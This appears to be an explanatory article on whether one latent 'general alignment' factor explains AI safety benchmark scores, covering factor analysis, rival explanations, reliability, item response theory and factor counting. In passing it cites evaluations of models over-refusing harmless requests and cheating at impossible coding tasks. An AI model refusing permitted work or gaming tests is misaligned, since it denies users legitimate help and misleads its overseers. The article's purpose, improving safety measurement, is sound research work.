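# Testing whether a single latent factor explains many AI safety metrics

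## What it means to say one hidden property explains many safety scores

Researchers test the safety of AI language models by scoring each one on many kinds of behaviour, such as how often it refuses harmful requests, whether it stays truthful under pressure, whether it accepts correction, and how easily a hostile prompt gets it to break its rules. Models that do well on one of these tests often do well on others. Some researchers infer that a single hidden property, sometimes called "general alignment", explains the scores. Psychologists have debated the same kind of claim since 1904, beginning with whether general intelligence explains schoolchildren's scores. Many of the statistical methods for testing such claims, especially factor analysis, grew out of that debate.

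### The table of scores and the one-factor model

The analysis starts with a table in which each row is an AI model and each column is a safety metric, a numerical score for one kind of safe or unsafe behaviour. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) filled in such a table for 24 models and 37 behaviours, and used it to claim that there is a general alignment factor. In the privacy protection column, scores range from 1.22 out of 5 for Mistral Large to 5.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

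Factor analysis starts from the correlations between metrics. To compute the correlation between two metrics, we rescale each metric to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models, multiply each model's two rescaled scores, and average the products. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. If it is near 1, the two metrics place the models in nearly the same relative positions. If it is 0, the metrics have no linear relationship.

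Rescaling removes the level of the scores, so two metrics can correlate just as strongly among models that refuse 30% of harmful requests as among models that refuse 95%. A test on which every model scores the same contributes nothing, and Petrova and Burden excluded 27 of their 904 test scenarios for that reason. Any factor derived from the correlations therefore describes how the models in the table differ, not how safe any of them is.

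The one-factor model is an equation for each column. In the notation of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, it reads:

X_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here X_i is a model's standardized score on metric i. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the latent factor, an unobserved variable that analysts infer from the correlations among scores. Each AI model has one value of η, which is the same in every equation, and by convention η has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The loading λ_i (lambda) is how strongly metric i depends on the factor. For standardized scores and a single factor, it equals the correlation between the score and the factor. The error ε_i (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, including luck and anything specific to that metric. It is independent of η and of the other metrics'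 errors.

That last condition does most of the work. To find the correlation r_ij that the model implies for metrics i and j, multiply their two equations and average over models:

r_ij = average of (λ_i η + ε_i)(λ_j η + ε_j)

Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain an error multiplied by η or by another error, and independence makes their averages zero. The remaining term is λ_i λ_j times the average of η², which is 1. So:

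r_ij = λ_i λ_j

The correlation between any two metrics is the product of their loadings. Suppose that four metrics have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. They might be the share of harmful requests refused, the share of truthful answers under pressure, the share of hostile prompts resisted and the share of corrections accepted. The model then fixes all six correlations:

| | Refusal (0.9) | Truthfulness (0.8) | Resistance (0.7) | Correction (0.6) |
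|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Truthfulness | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Resistance | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Correction | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

An analyst sees only the correlations and has to infer the loadings from them. Multiplying refusal's correlations with truthfulness and resistance, then dividing by the correlation between those two, cancels their loadings and leaves 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, the square of refusal's loading. A metric's squared loading is also the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for refusal but only 36% for correction.

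The same cancelling makes the model refutable, because it requires the ratio of two metrics' correlations with a third to be the same whichever third metric is used. Refusal correlates 1.125 times as strongly as truthfulness does with both resistance (0.63 against 0.56) and correction (0.54 against 0.48), since both ratios must equal 0.9/0.8. Three metrics give only three correlations to fit with three loadings, so the model can match almost any three positive correlations, and a match is not evidence for it. Four metrics give six correlations for four loadings, which leaves two restrictions that data can violate. A table with 37 metrics has 666 correlations for 37 loadings, which leaves 629 restrictions.

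The psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), found roughly this pattern among 22 boys at a preparatory school. He correlated their places in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two tones apart. Classics correlated with the other four measures between 1.02 and 1.16 times as strongly as French did, close to the constant ratio that one factor requires. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities share one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", a phrase that allows for more than one factor. He found an exception when he compared two Latin papers with two French papers. What the Latin papers shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the French papers shared, so each pair had something in common that the other lacked. Tests that closely resemble each other, as many safety tests do, tend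 to share something beyond the general factor.

### Three claims of rising strength

Saying that one factor "explains" a set of safety scores may mean only that one number summarizes them well. A stronger claim is that a one-factor model fits, so that the correlation between any two scores equals the product of their loadings on the factor, apart from sampling error. A third claim is that a real property of the AI models causes the scores. One number can summarize the scores well even if a one-factor model doesn't fit, and a one-factor model can fit even if no single property causes the scores.

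People usually cite a large first principal component as evidence of a good summary. This component is a weighted sum of the columns, with weights chosen so that it carries as much of the total variance as possible. In the four-metric example, it carries 67%. A different set of four metrics, two for refusal and two for honesty, could have correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 across pairs. Every correlation is positive and the first component carries 65%, but no single factor could have produced these correlations. If one factor had, the first refusal test's correlation with each of the two remaining tests would be the same multiple of the first honesty test's correlation with that test. Instead, it is twice as large for the second refusal test and half as large for the second honesty test. Two factors that correlate with each other at 0.5 reproduce the table exactly.

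There is also a conceptual objection to treating a component as a cause of the scores, which is that it is calculated from them. Discussing personality tests, Borsboom (2006) wrote that indicators "cause" a component score in much the way that item scores cause their sum.

Even if a one-factor model matches the correlations perfectly, the fit doesn't show what the factor is, because the derivation of r_ij = λ_i λ_j doesn't depend on the meaning of η. The same six correlations follow if η is general capability, or how much the judge who marked the answers favours each model. The factor also need not be continuous. If half of the models have η = 1 and half have η = −1, as if only the first half had thorough safety training, η still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correlations do not change.

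*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) generalizes this result: correlations alone cannot distinguish five personality factors from six personality types. The paper also recalls a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test items. The outcomes fit the Rasch model, a standard model of tests that measure one ability, perfectly, even though there was no coin-tossing ability to measure.

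Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three readings of a latent variable such as η. For the realist, it exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and it causes the scores. For the constructivist, it is a creation of the human mind. For the operationalist, it is a "numerical trick", only a weighted sum of the scores. The last two are summary readings, which let a researcher use the number without believing in a property behind it.

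They argue that factor analysis makes sense only on the realist reading. An analyst who estimates an AI model's position on the factor accepts that the estimate may be wrong, which is possible only if the position has a true value. Also, if the factor is just the weighted sum, then every set of tests defines its own factor, and it is meaningless to say that a refusal test and an honesty test measure the same thing. They concede that they have shown realism to be the natural reading of the method, not the only possible one. The argument also concerns what users of the factor model commit themselves to. It gives no evidence that the property exists, so it does not resolve the problem illustrated by the coin tosses.

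In a stricter causal reading, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call a factor model structural if outside causes affect the metrics only through η and the metrics themselves have no effect on anything later. This assumes much more than the equation does. Suppose that models with high refusal scores cause fewer harmful incidents after release. A general disposition might produce both the refusals and the safe record, or the refusals themselves might prevent the incidents while the disposition does nothing. The one-factor model can fit equally well in either case.

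### The rival explanations

A fitted factor is therefore only one possible explanation of why the scores correlate, and data about AI already support some of the others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors fit much better than one. One pair of those factors correlates at 0.65, and another pair hardly correlates at all. Petrova and Burden report that scores on the general factor correlate at 0.72 with an index of general capability. They also acknowledge that developers could have produced the whole pattern by applying similar training across many objectives.

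A single grader, a Claude model, also marked every behaviour in their table. Psychologists use the word halo when a rater's overall impression influences ratings of separate traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in twelve AI judges marking student essays and found an average leftover correlation between traits of 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. That is within the range of human raters, but this is not very reassuring, because a review by Podsakoff and colleagues concluded that the conditions for bias from shared measurement methods are common in psychology and management research and the remedies are imperfect.

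Other alternatives to a single hidden property come from the debate over intelligence. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) shows that abilities that help one another grow can produce all-positive correlations without a common source. Another old proposal is that any two tests draw on some of the same small processes. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, a modern version of this proposal is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's single factor.

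Finally, the safety score may be an index, like socioeconomic status in an example from Borsboom and colleagues. Researchers compute status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status, but an increase in status doesn't cause a pay rise. Borsboom and colleagues call this kind of model formative, and they call the one-factor model, in which the arrows run from the factor to the scores, reflective.

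| Rival explanation | Why the scores correlate | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Several correlated factors | Refusal, honesty and other properties are distinct but tend to go together | The estimated correlations between the factors are close to 1 |
| A general factor plus narrower ones | All metrics share one factor, and similar metrics share something further | Similar metrics show no leftover correlation once the general factor is accounted for |
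| Capability | More capable models understand every test better | The correlations are as strong among models of equal capability |
| Shared training within a developer | Each developer applies its own package of separate safety measures | The correlations are as strong among models that had the same package |
| A shared grader | One judge's general impression colours all the scores | The correlations stay the same when unrelated graders or automatic checks mark each metric |
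| Metrics that influence one another | Gains in one behaviour produce gains in another | Changing one behaviour on its own leaves the others where they were |
| Many small overlapping causes | Any two metrics draw on some of the same minor skills and habits | Metrics built to have no such skills in common still correlate |
| An index that its components define | The components may correlate for any reason, or not at all | An outside cause moves all the components in proportion to their loadings |

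More than one of the rival explanations can be true at once. Distinct factors and narrower factors usually change the pattern of correlations, so an analyst can detect them with a large enough table of scores. But capability or a shared grader can itself be the single factor that the model labels η. If capability drives all the scores, the one-factor model may fit perfectly, and the only mistake is calling the factor "alignment". To detect that mistake, an analyst needs information from outside the table, such as a measure of capability, a second grader, or the training history of each model.

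The opposite extreme from a single factor is the assumption that the metrics have nothing in common. *AI Cartography* (2026) models this for capability benchmarks by giving each benchmark its own factor and fixing all correlations between factors at zero, and describes it as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. Any of the eight rivals to a general factor can also do better than this model, so rejecting it does not support a general factor in particular.

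### What turns on the answer

Testing is expensive, so the first practical use of a general factor would be to run fewer tests. Petrova and Burden suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours might serve as proxies for alignment in general. In the four-metric example, where the one-factor model is exactly true, the best metric is refusal. It correlates with correction at 0.54 and so predicts 29% of correction's variance. Adding truthfulness and resistance raises the figure to about 32%. More tests that fit the model could not raise it above 36%, the square of correction's own loading. A few tests can therefore stand in for the factor but not for a metric with a low loading, which still has to be tested directly if it measures a dangerous behaviour.

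Real safety tests may be worse substitutes for one another than this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how benchmarks with the same label rank AI models. Capability benchmarks that shared a label consistently agreed. Correlations within the refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection labels varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A refusal score from one benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to a refusal score from another. The tests may still be well built, since a concept such as bias may have several dimensions.

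A few tests can substitute for the rest as long as their scores stay correlated, whatever the reason for the correlation. The reason matters once people start to rely on those few tests. If the scores are correlated only because developers have so far trained for everything at once, a developer who trains only for the three tests on the short list will break the correlation with the others.

Under the structural interpretation, improving one behaviour should improve the others only if the training changes the general factor, η. Training that raises η by one standard deviation raises the four metrics in the example by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. Training that changes only what is specific to refusal changes the refusal score but not the other three.

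Correlations across different models at one time don't establish what will happen when training changes a single model. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor that explains why people differ in test scores need not operate inside any one of them, and that one that fits a population may fail for most of its members. Differences in height do carry over to individuals, since platform shoes let a short person reach a shelf just as a taller person would, but no comparable intervention is known for intelligence. In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable must act within the individual to be a cause at all. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that the objection highlights how strong the assumptions behind these models are. With AI models, developers can at least investigate the question experimentally by retraining a model and testing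 it again.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. They compared it with a model trained on the standard data with the same amount of compute. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Yet the average correlation between alignment evaluations across OpenAI's own models was only 0.107, so tests improved together under training even though their scores were weakly correlated across models. A single factor could explain this improvement, but so could behaviours that influence one another or many small habits that each affect several tests. The gains were also uneven. The model gained 26.4 points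 on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, but only 3.7 points, too few to rule out chance, on a test of general misalignment.

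## Choosing models and metrics and preparing the scores

The correlations between metrics depend on which models and metrics are included and how the analyst scores them. Each of these choices can create a factor or hide one.

### Which models to include

Suppose refusal and truthfulness are unrelated among last year's models and among this year's, but this year's models score two within-year standard deviations higher on both. In a table with equal numbers from each year, the two metrics correlate at 0.5, because the gap between the years supplies half of the variance in each. A factor fitted to that table describes progress from one year to the next. It would not help anyone use refusal scores to predict which of two current models is more truthful.

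Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, warns of this problem in capability benchmarks, where early models do badly at everything and late ones do well at everything. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average fell to 0.48.

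Testing only the most advanced models causes the opposite problem, which statisticians call range restriction. When models differ little on the factor, it can explain little of the difference in their scores. In the earlier example, refusal and truthfulness have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and so correlate at 0.72. If the factor's standard deviation is half as large among frontier models, but its effect on each score and the variance of the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.40. For resistance and correction, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, it falls from 0.42 to 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero in a small sample.

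Selecting models can restrict the range of their safety scores even when the selection uses another variable. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, in which people are selected on the variable itself, from indirect restriction, in which they are selected on a correlated variable. A developer that releases only models above some refusal rate restricts refusal directly. If capability and refusal are correlated, a researcher who picks the top 20 models on a capability leaderboard restricts refusal indirectly.

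Range restriction can be hard to distinguish from a real change, as Krakauer's results show. On four capability benchmarks, the first principal component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onward. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models specialized for reasoning. A narrower range of ability could also lower the figure, and four models are far too few to tell which explanation is right. With only four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

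The right set of models depends on the claim. Testing a claim about current frontier models requires a table of those models, even though the correlations will be smaller. If the table covers several years, the analyst should also report the correlations within each year. Many models in any such table are also related to one another, so it contains less information than a table of the same number of unrelated models would.

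### Which metrics to include

Near-duplicate tests can produce a factor that mostly reflects what those tests share. Suppose that a refusal test, an honesty test and a correction test all correlate with one another at 0.2. The first principal component explains 47% of the variance and correlates at 0.68 with each test. If we add three more refusal tests that correlate at 0.8 with the first and with one another, and at 0.2 with the honesty and correction tests, the component's share rises to 59%. It now correlates at 0.91 with every refusal test and at only 0.31 with the other two, so it mainly measures refusal, even though the models are the same.

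Metrics often overlap. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a single general factor to six capability benchmarks and found that two knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, were more strongly correlated than the factor explained. The simplest remedy is to average near-duplicates into one metric before the analysis. The analyst should identify duplicates by reading the tests' prompts, because grouping tests by their correlations would use the same patterns the analysis is meant to test.

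Leaving out a kind of test can also make one factor look better than it should. For example, a table might omit tests of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A table with scores only for harmful requests would show a clean factor, and an analyst might call it safety when much of it is a general readiness to refuse.

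The trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance doesn't appear in every set of models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a correlation of −0.032 between the two across 21 open-weight models. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.80% of harmless requests and complying harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

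Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams defined safety. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, so refusing more often raises both their scores. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) also gave credit for safe answers and still found a strong trade-off. In its tests, Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of harmful prompts safely but answered only 67.8% of harmless ones, while Gemini 3 answered all the harmless ones and handled 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. The trade-off depends on the models and the scoring, so a table of scores needs over-refusal tests to show whether it is present.

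### Which direction counts as safe

An analyst who includes over-refusal has to decide which end of its scale counts as safer. A higher score could mean that a cautious model refuses more of everything, or that a well-behaved model answers harmless requests. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) adopts the second convention, treating a high refusal rate as good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones.

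Three invented models show what happens to an average under each convention:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average of the two refusal rates | Average of harmful refused and harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| Lenient | 70% | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The average of the refusal rates measures strictness. The last column measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and all three models score the same on it. Neither average is wrong, but a reader who sees only "safety score: 75%" for each model would not know how differently they behave. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reversing one over-refusal test made a composite of three refusal benchmarks much easier to reproduce from 25 prompts, raising the rank correlation with the full composite from 0.79 to 0.96.

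Averaging metrics can cancel a signal even when all of them are labelled "safety". Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard whose safety score averaged seven tests of refusal with two that check whether the model's output contains harmful language. They compared the leaderboard's safety ranking with a ranking on newly generated harmful prompts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was −0.016 for the full average and 0.670 for the seven refusal tests alone. Models that answered at length scored higher on the two output tests but lower on the refusal tests.

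Reversing a metric changes the sign of its loading but not its size, so a one-factor model fits equally well either way. A general factor requires nearly all loadings to have the same sign, but an analyst can always achieve that by reversing the metrics that load negatively. Each metric's direction therefore has to come from what the metric means. For example, if the analyst scores over-refusal as the share of harmless requests answered, a negative loading indicates a trade-off, which reversing the metric would hide.

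### Ceiling effects

A test that nearly every model passes adds little to a factor analysis. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on the Anthropic Red Team prompts. On a test of 100 prompts with a true pass rate of 97%, chance alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of only one point, about three quarters of the variance in their scores is noise. The test's correlations with other metrics will then be small even if it measures the same property as they do.

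Harder prompts can reveal differences between models that easier prompts don't show. When Deniz and colleagues generated new harmful prompts, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 14.1 to 47.7 points. Gemma-3-27B was less safe on the new prompts than the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, at 85.5% against 93.8%, although the two had been about one point apart on the old tests.

Ceiling effects can also create factors. *Risky Business*, a study of survey data, lists skewed items and items of widely differing difficulty among the conditions that raise the risk of finding too many factors. In *Validation of the Parental Playfulness Questionnaire in a Russian sample*, an analysis of 20 questions produced three factors, which separated the directly worded questions, the questions near their ceiling and the reverse-scored questions. The researchers concluded that the factors reflected wording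 rather than playfulness. A table of safety metrics that mixes saturated tests, harder tests and reversed over-refusal tests could split in the same way.

Researchers often replace each pass rate p with its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the logit scale, moving from 98% to 99% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. Kearns used a version adjusted for guessing. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. With transformed scores from the same models, the largest three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, and the factor model fitted better. The transformation did not change any model's rank on any task, so the dominant factor depended partly on the choice of scale.

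### Reliability

The reliability of a metric is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models. As *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains, a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance is real and 30% is measurement error. Error that is independent across metrics adds to each metric's variance but not to their covariance, so it shrinks the correlation:

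r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

Unreliable metrics lower the observed correlation between two properties, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.80 and the metrics have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.80 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.60.

Attenuation from measurement error weakens a factor but preserves the one-factor pattern. Each loading is multiplied by the square root of that metric's reliability, and correlations remain products of loadings. A low observed loading can therefore reflect either an unreliable metric or a weak relationship to the factor. For example, a metric with a true loading of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 has an observed loading of 0.64, as does a perfectly reliable metric with a true loading of 0.64. Errors that metrics share, for instance because one grader marked them all, raise correlations instead.

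Different ways of estimating reliability capture different kinds of error. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the test with the same prompts and then with reworded ones, which tests sensitivity to wording. Both are still needed when the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, is set to zero. Another method, which needs only one run of the test, is to split the prompts into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Because each half is shorter than the full test, the Spearman-Brown formula converts the correlation r into 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.67 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.80.

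Scores that are stable across runs can still vary between judges, and repeating a test with only one judge would not reveal this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of a questionnaire about the models' own traits. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), four AI judges rated the same responses, and the consistency of their rankings for safety and relevance ranged from 0.26 to 0.73.

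Dividing an observed correlation by √(rel_x × rel_y) estimates the true correlation. This correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If the analyst in the example had wrongly estimated both reliabilities at 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. Underestimating reliability makes distinct properties look like one, so both the raw and corrected correlations belong in the results.

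### Pass rates or item-level models

A pass rate treats every prompt alike. Item response theory instead models each response. Its two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ (theta) is the AI model's latent ability on that benchmark. The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination a is how sharply that chance rises around that point. A model one unit above a prompt's difficulty has an 88% chance of responding safely if a = 2 but only a 62% chance if a = 0.5, so the prompt with a = 2 separates safer models from less safe ones much better.

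Item-level modelling often changes model rankings little. Across six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between estimated abilities and raw pass rates. They recommend item-level modelling for costly tests that will be reused on many models, and the full benchmark with plain scores for a single evaluation. For a factor analysis, item-level data are also useful when models answered different prompts or when one benchmark may mix several behaviours. These data can also expose faulty prompts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged a safety item whose preferred answer contained a made-up slang meaning for "brown rice", while the rejected answer correctly called the question nonsensical.

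Item-level models can also spread out scores near a ceiling. In Spagliardi and colleagues' data, the 67 AI models scoring above 95% had abilities from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread may be noise, because the information a prompt gives about ability, a²P(1 − P), is about 25 times smaller at P = 0.99 than at P = 0.5. Differences among the safest models therefore depend on a few failures.

Small samples can also make the best-fitting discrimination infinite. This happens when a prompt perfectly divides the tested models into a safer and a less safe group, which some prompts will do by luck when there are thousands of prompts and fewer than 200 models. Regularization prevents infinite estimates by adding a prior distribution that makes extreme values unlikely. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured the benefit by fitting the statistical model separately to two halves of the sample.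 The 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half without priors, and 68% with them. *HBMIRT* (Wagner, Zitzmann and Hecht, 2024) provides software that uses hierarchical priors for the same purpose. These priors estimate the typical spread of the item parameters from the data.

Even well-estimated item parameters depend on which models were tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used models below 20 billion parameters and cautions that prompts may rank differently in difficulty and discrimination for frontier models.

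### Decisions to fix before seeing the results

An analyst who tries many combinations of these choices can probably find one that favours a single factor and another that doesn't. The protection is to write down the following before computing any correlations:

- the population of models the claim is about, and the years or capability bands to analyze separately
- the metrics, including at least one test of over-refusal, and which near-duplicates to merge
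- the direction of each metric, with a reason based on its meaning
- the pass rate above which a test counts as saturated, and whether to drop it or replace it with a harder one
- raw scores, logits or estimated abilities, with any priors
- how to estimate reliability, and the lowest value acceptable

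## Counting factors with exploratory factor analysis

Exploratory factor analysis estimates how many factors underlie a table of scores, and which metrics depend on each, without fixing either in advance. The analyst computes the correlation between every pair of metrics, extracts factors from those correlations, decides how many to keep, rotates them to make them easier to interpret, and reads the loadings. A one-factor claim depends most on the choice of how many factors to keep, and the common rules for choosing often give different answers.

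### Eigenvalues and explained variance

Each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the variance of one principal component. The first component is the weighted sum of the standardized metrics that varies most across models, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the most variable sum, under the same constraint, that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as metrics. Each standardized metric has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of metrics.

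In the example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first component has weights of 0.54 for refusal, 0.52 for truthfulness, 0.49 for resistance and 0.44 for correction. The four eigenvalues are 2.69, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.27. A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the number of metrics, so the first component explains 2.69/4, or 67%.

That share is largely a restatement of the mean correlation. If p metrics all correlate with one another at r, the first component weights them equally and its eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. Dividing by p gives:

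share = r + (1 − r)/p

The four metrics have a mean correlation of 0.56, for which the formula also gives 67%. When the correlations are unequal, the formula gives a lower bound on the first component's share of the variance, because the best weights explain at least as much variance as equal ones. In the table that Petrova and Burden analyzed, the mean correlation among 37 behaviours is 0.540, so the first component must explain at least 55% of the variance, and they report 60.2%.

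The share therefore can't distinguish one factor from two. In the earlier two-factor table, the two refusal tests and two honesty tests correlate at 0.8 within each pair and 0.4 across pairs, and the first component explains 65% of the variance. The first component also explains 65% when four metrics all correlate at 0.533, the mean correlation in that table, even though a single factor fits those metrics exactly.

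### Why Cronbach's alpha does not test for one factor

Researchers often support a one-factor claim with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for the reliability of a total score. For standardized metrics with mean correlation r̄, it is:

α = p r̄ / (1 + (p − 1) r̄)

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) point out in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* that Cronbach's alpha depends on the average covariance between items, but the information about the number of factors lies in how the covariances are distributed. They recommend alpha only as a lower bound on the reliability of the total score.

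Suppose a table has twenty metrics in two blocks of ten. Metrics in the same block correlate at 0.6, and metrics in different blocks don't correlate at all. Of the 190 pairs, 90 lie within a block, so the mean correlation is 90 × 0.6 / 190 = 0.284. Alpha is then 20 × 0.284 / (1 + 19 × 0.284), or about 0.89. Most researchers would call that excellent, although two independent factors produced the scores. The eigenvalues show the two blocks, because the first two are 6.4 and the other eighteen are 0.4.

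Alpha can also be low when one factor explains every correlation. Four metrics that each load 0.3 on a single factor correlate at only 0.09 with one another and have an alpha of 0.28.

Adding metrics raises alpha even if the number of factors stays the same. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites an example by Cortina with three independent dimensions and correlations of 0.30 between items within each dimension. Alpha is 0.28 with six items in total and 0.64 with eighteen. Petrova and Burden's 37 metrics have a mean correlation of 0.540, which implies an alpha of about 0.98, the figure they report. Most of their first component's share of the variance follows from the same mean correlation, so that share and alpha are not separate evidence for one factor.

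Researchers in other fields also often mistake a high Cronbach's alpha for evidence of a single factor. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes researchers who took alphas of 0.90 to 0.92 as a sign that their survey measured one construct.

### Extracting components or factors

Principal component analysis and common factor analysis treat the diagonal of the correlation matrix differently. Principal component analysis leaves each metric's correlation with itself at 1, so the components have to account for all of the metric's variance, including measurement error and variance specific to that metric. Common factor analysis replaces each 1 with the metric's communality, which is the share of its variance that the common factors explain. The remaining share is the metric's uniqueness.

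The communalities in the four-metric example are the squared loadings: 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. With these on its diagonal, the correlation matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 2.30. The factor explains 2.30/4, or 57.5%, of the total variance and all of the shared variance. The first principal component explains more, 67%, because it also includes some of each metric's unique variance.

An analyst doesn't know the communalities at the start, so principal axis factoring estimates them iteratively. A usual first guess is the share of a metric's variance that the other metrics predict, which is about 32% for correction. The analyst puts the guesses on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, computes loadings, squares them to get new communalities, and repeats until the values settle. For correction, they settle at the true value of 36%. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and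 colleagues, 2025) used this method to analyze 60 language models on 44 tasks. Another method, minimum-residual extraction, searches directly for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations off the diagonal.

Treating a component as the factor overstates the weaker loadings. The first component correlates with the four metrics at 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73, while the true loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying the component's correlations with resistance and correction gives a predicted correlation of 0.58 between those two metrics, but their actual correlation is 0.42.

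Components and factors can give very different scores on real data. When Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis with components, the models' scores on matching dimensions had rank correlations of only 0.49 to 0.73 with the factor-based scores. Several components depended mostly on a single task, so they reflected something specific to that task rather than a skill shared across tasks.

Component analysis alone can't test a claim about a latent cause, because it fits any table of scores. All the components together reproduce any correlation matrix exactly, and the first component explains at least 25% of the variance even when four metrics are unrelated. A one-factor model can test the claim because it can fail to fit the data.

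### Parallel analysis

Random scores also produce eigenvalues above 1, because chance correlations in a finite sample are rarely exactly zero. Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, uses random data to estimate how large an eigenvalue chance alone would produce:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Create a random table with the same number of models and metrics. One way is to draw random normal numbers. Another is to shuffle each column of the real table separately, which keeps every metric's distribution but breaks its connection to the other metrics.
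3. Compute and sort the eigenvalues of the random table's correlation matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, and record the mean or the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on.
5. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the threshold for the largest random one, then the second with the second. Stop at the first real eigenvalue that does not exceed its threshold, and keep the factors before it.

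For large tables, the largest eigenvalue from random data is close to (1 + √(p/n))², where p is the number of metrics and n is the number of models. With 20 metrics and 100 models, that is about 2.1. With 37 metrics and 24 models, it is about 5.0, so a first component that explains 14% of the variance could be due to chance.

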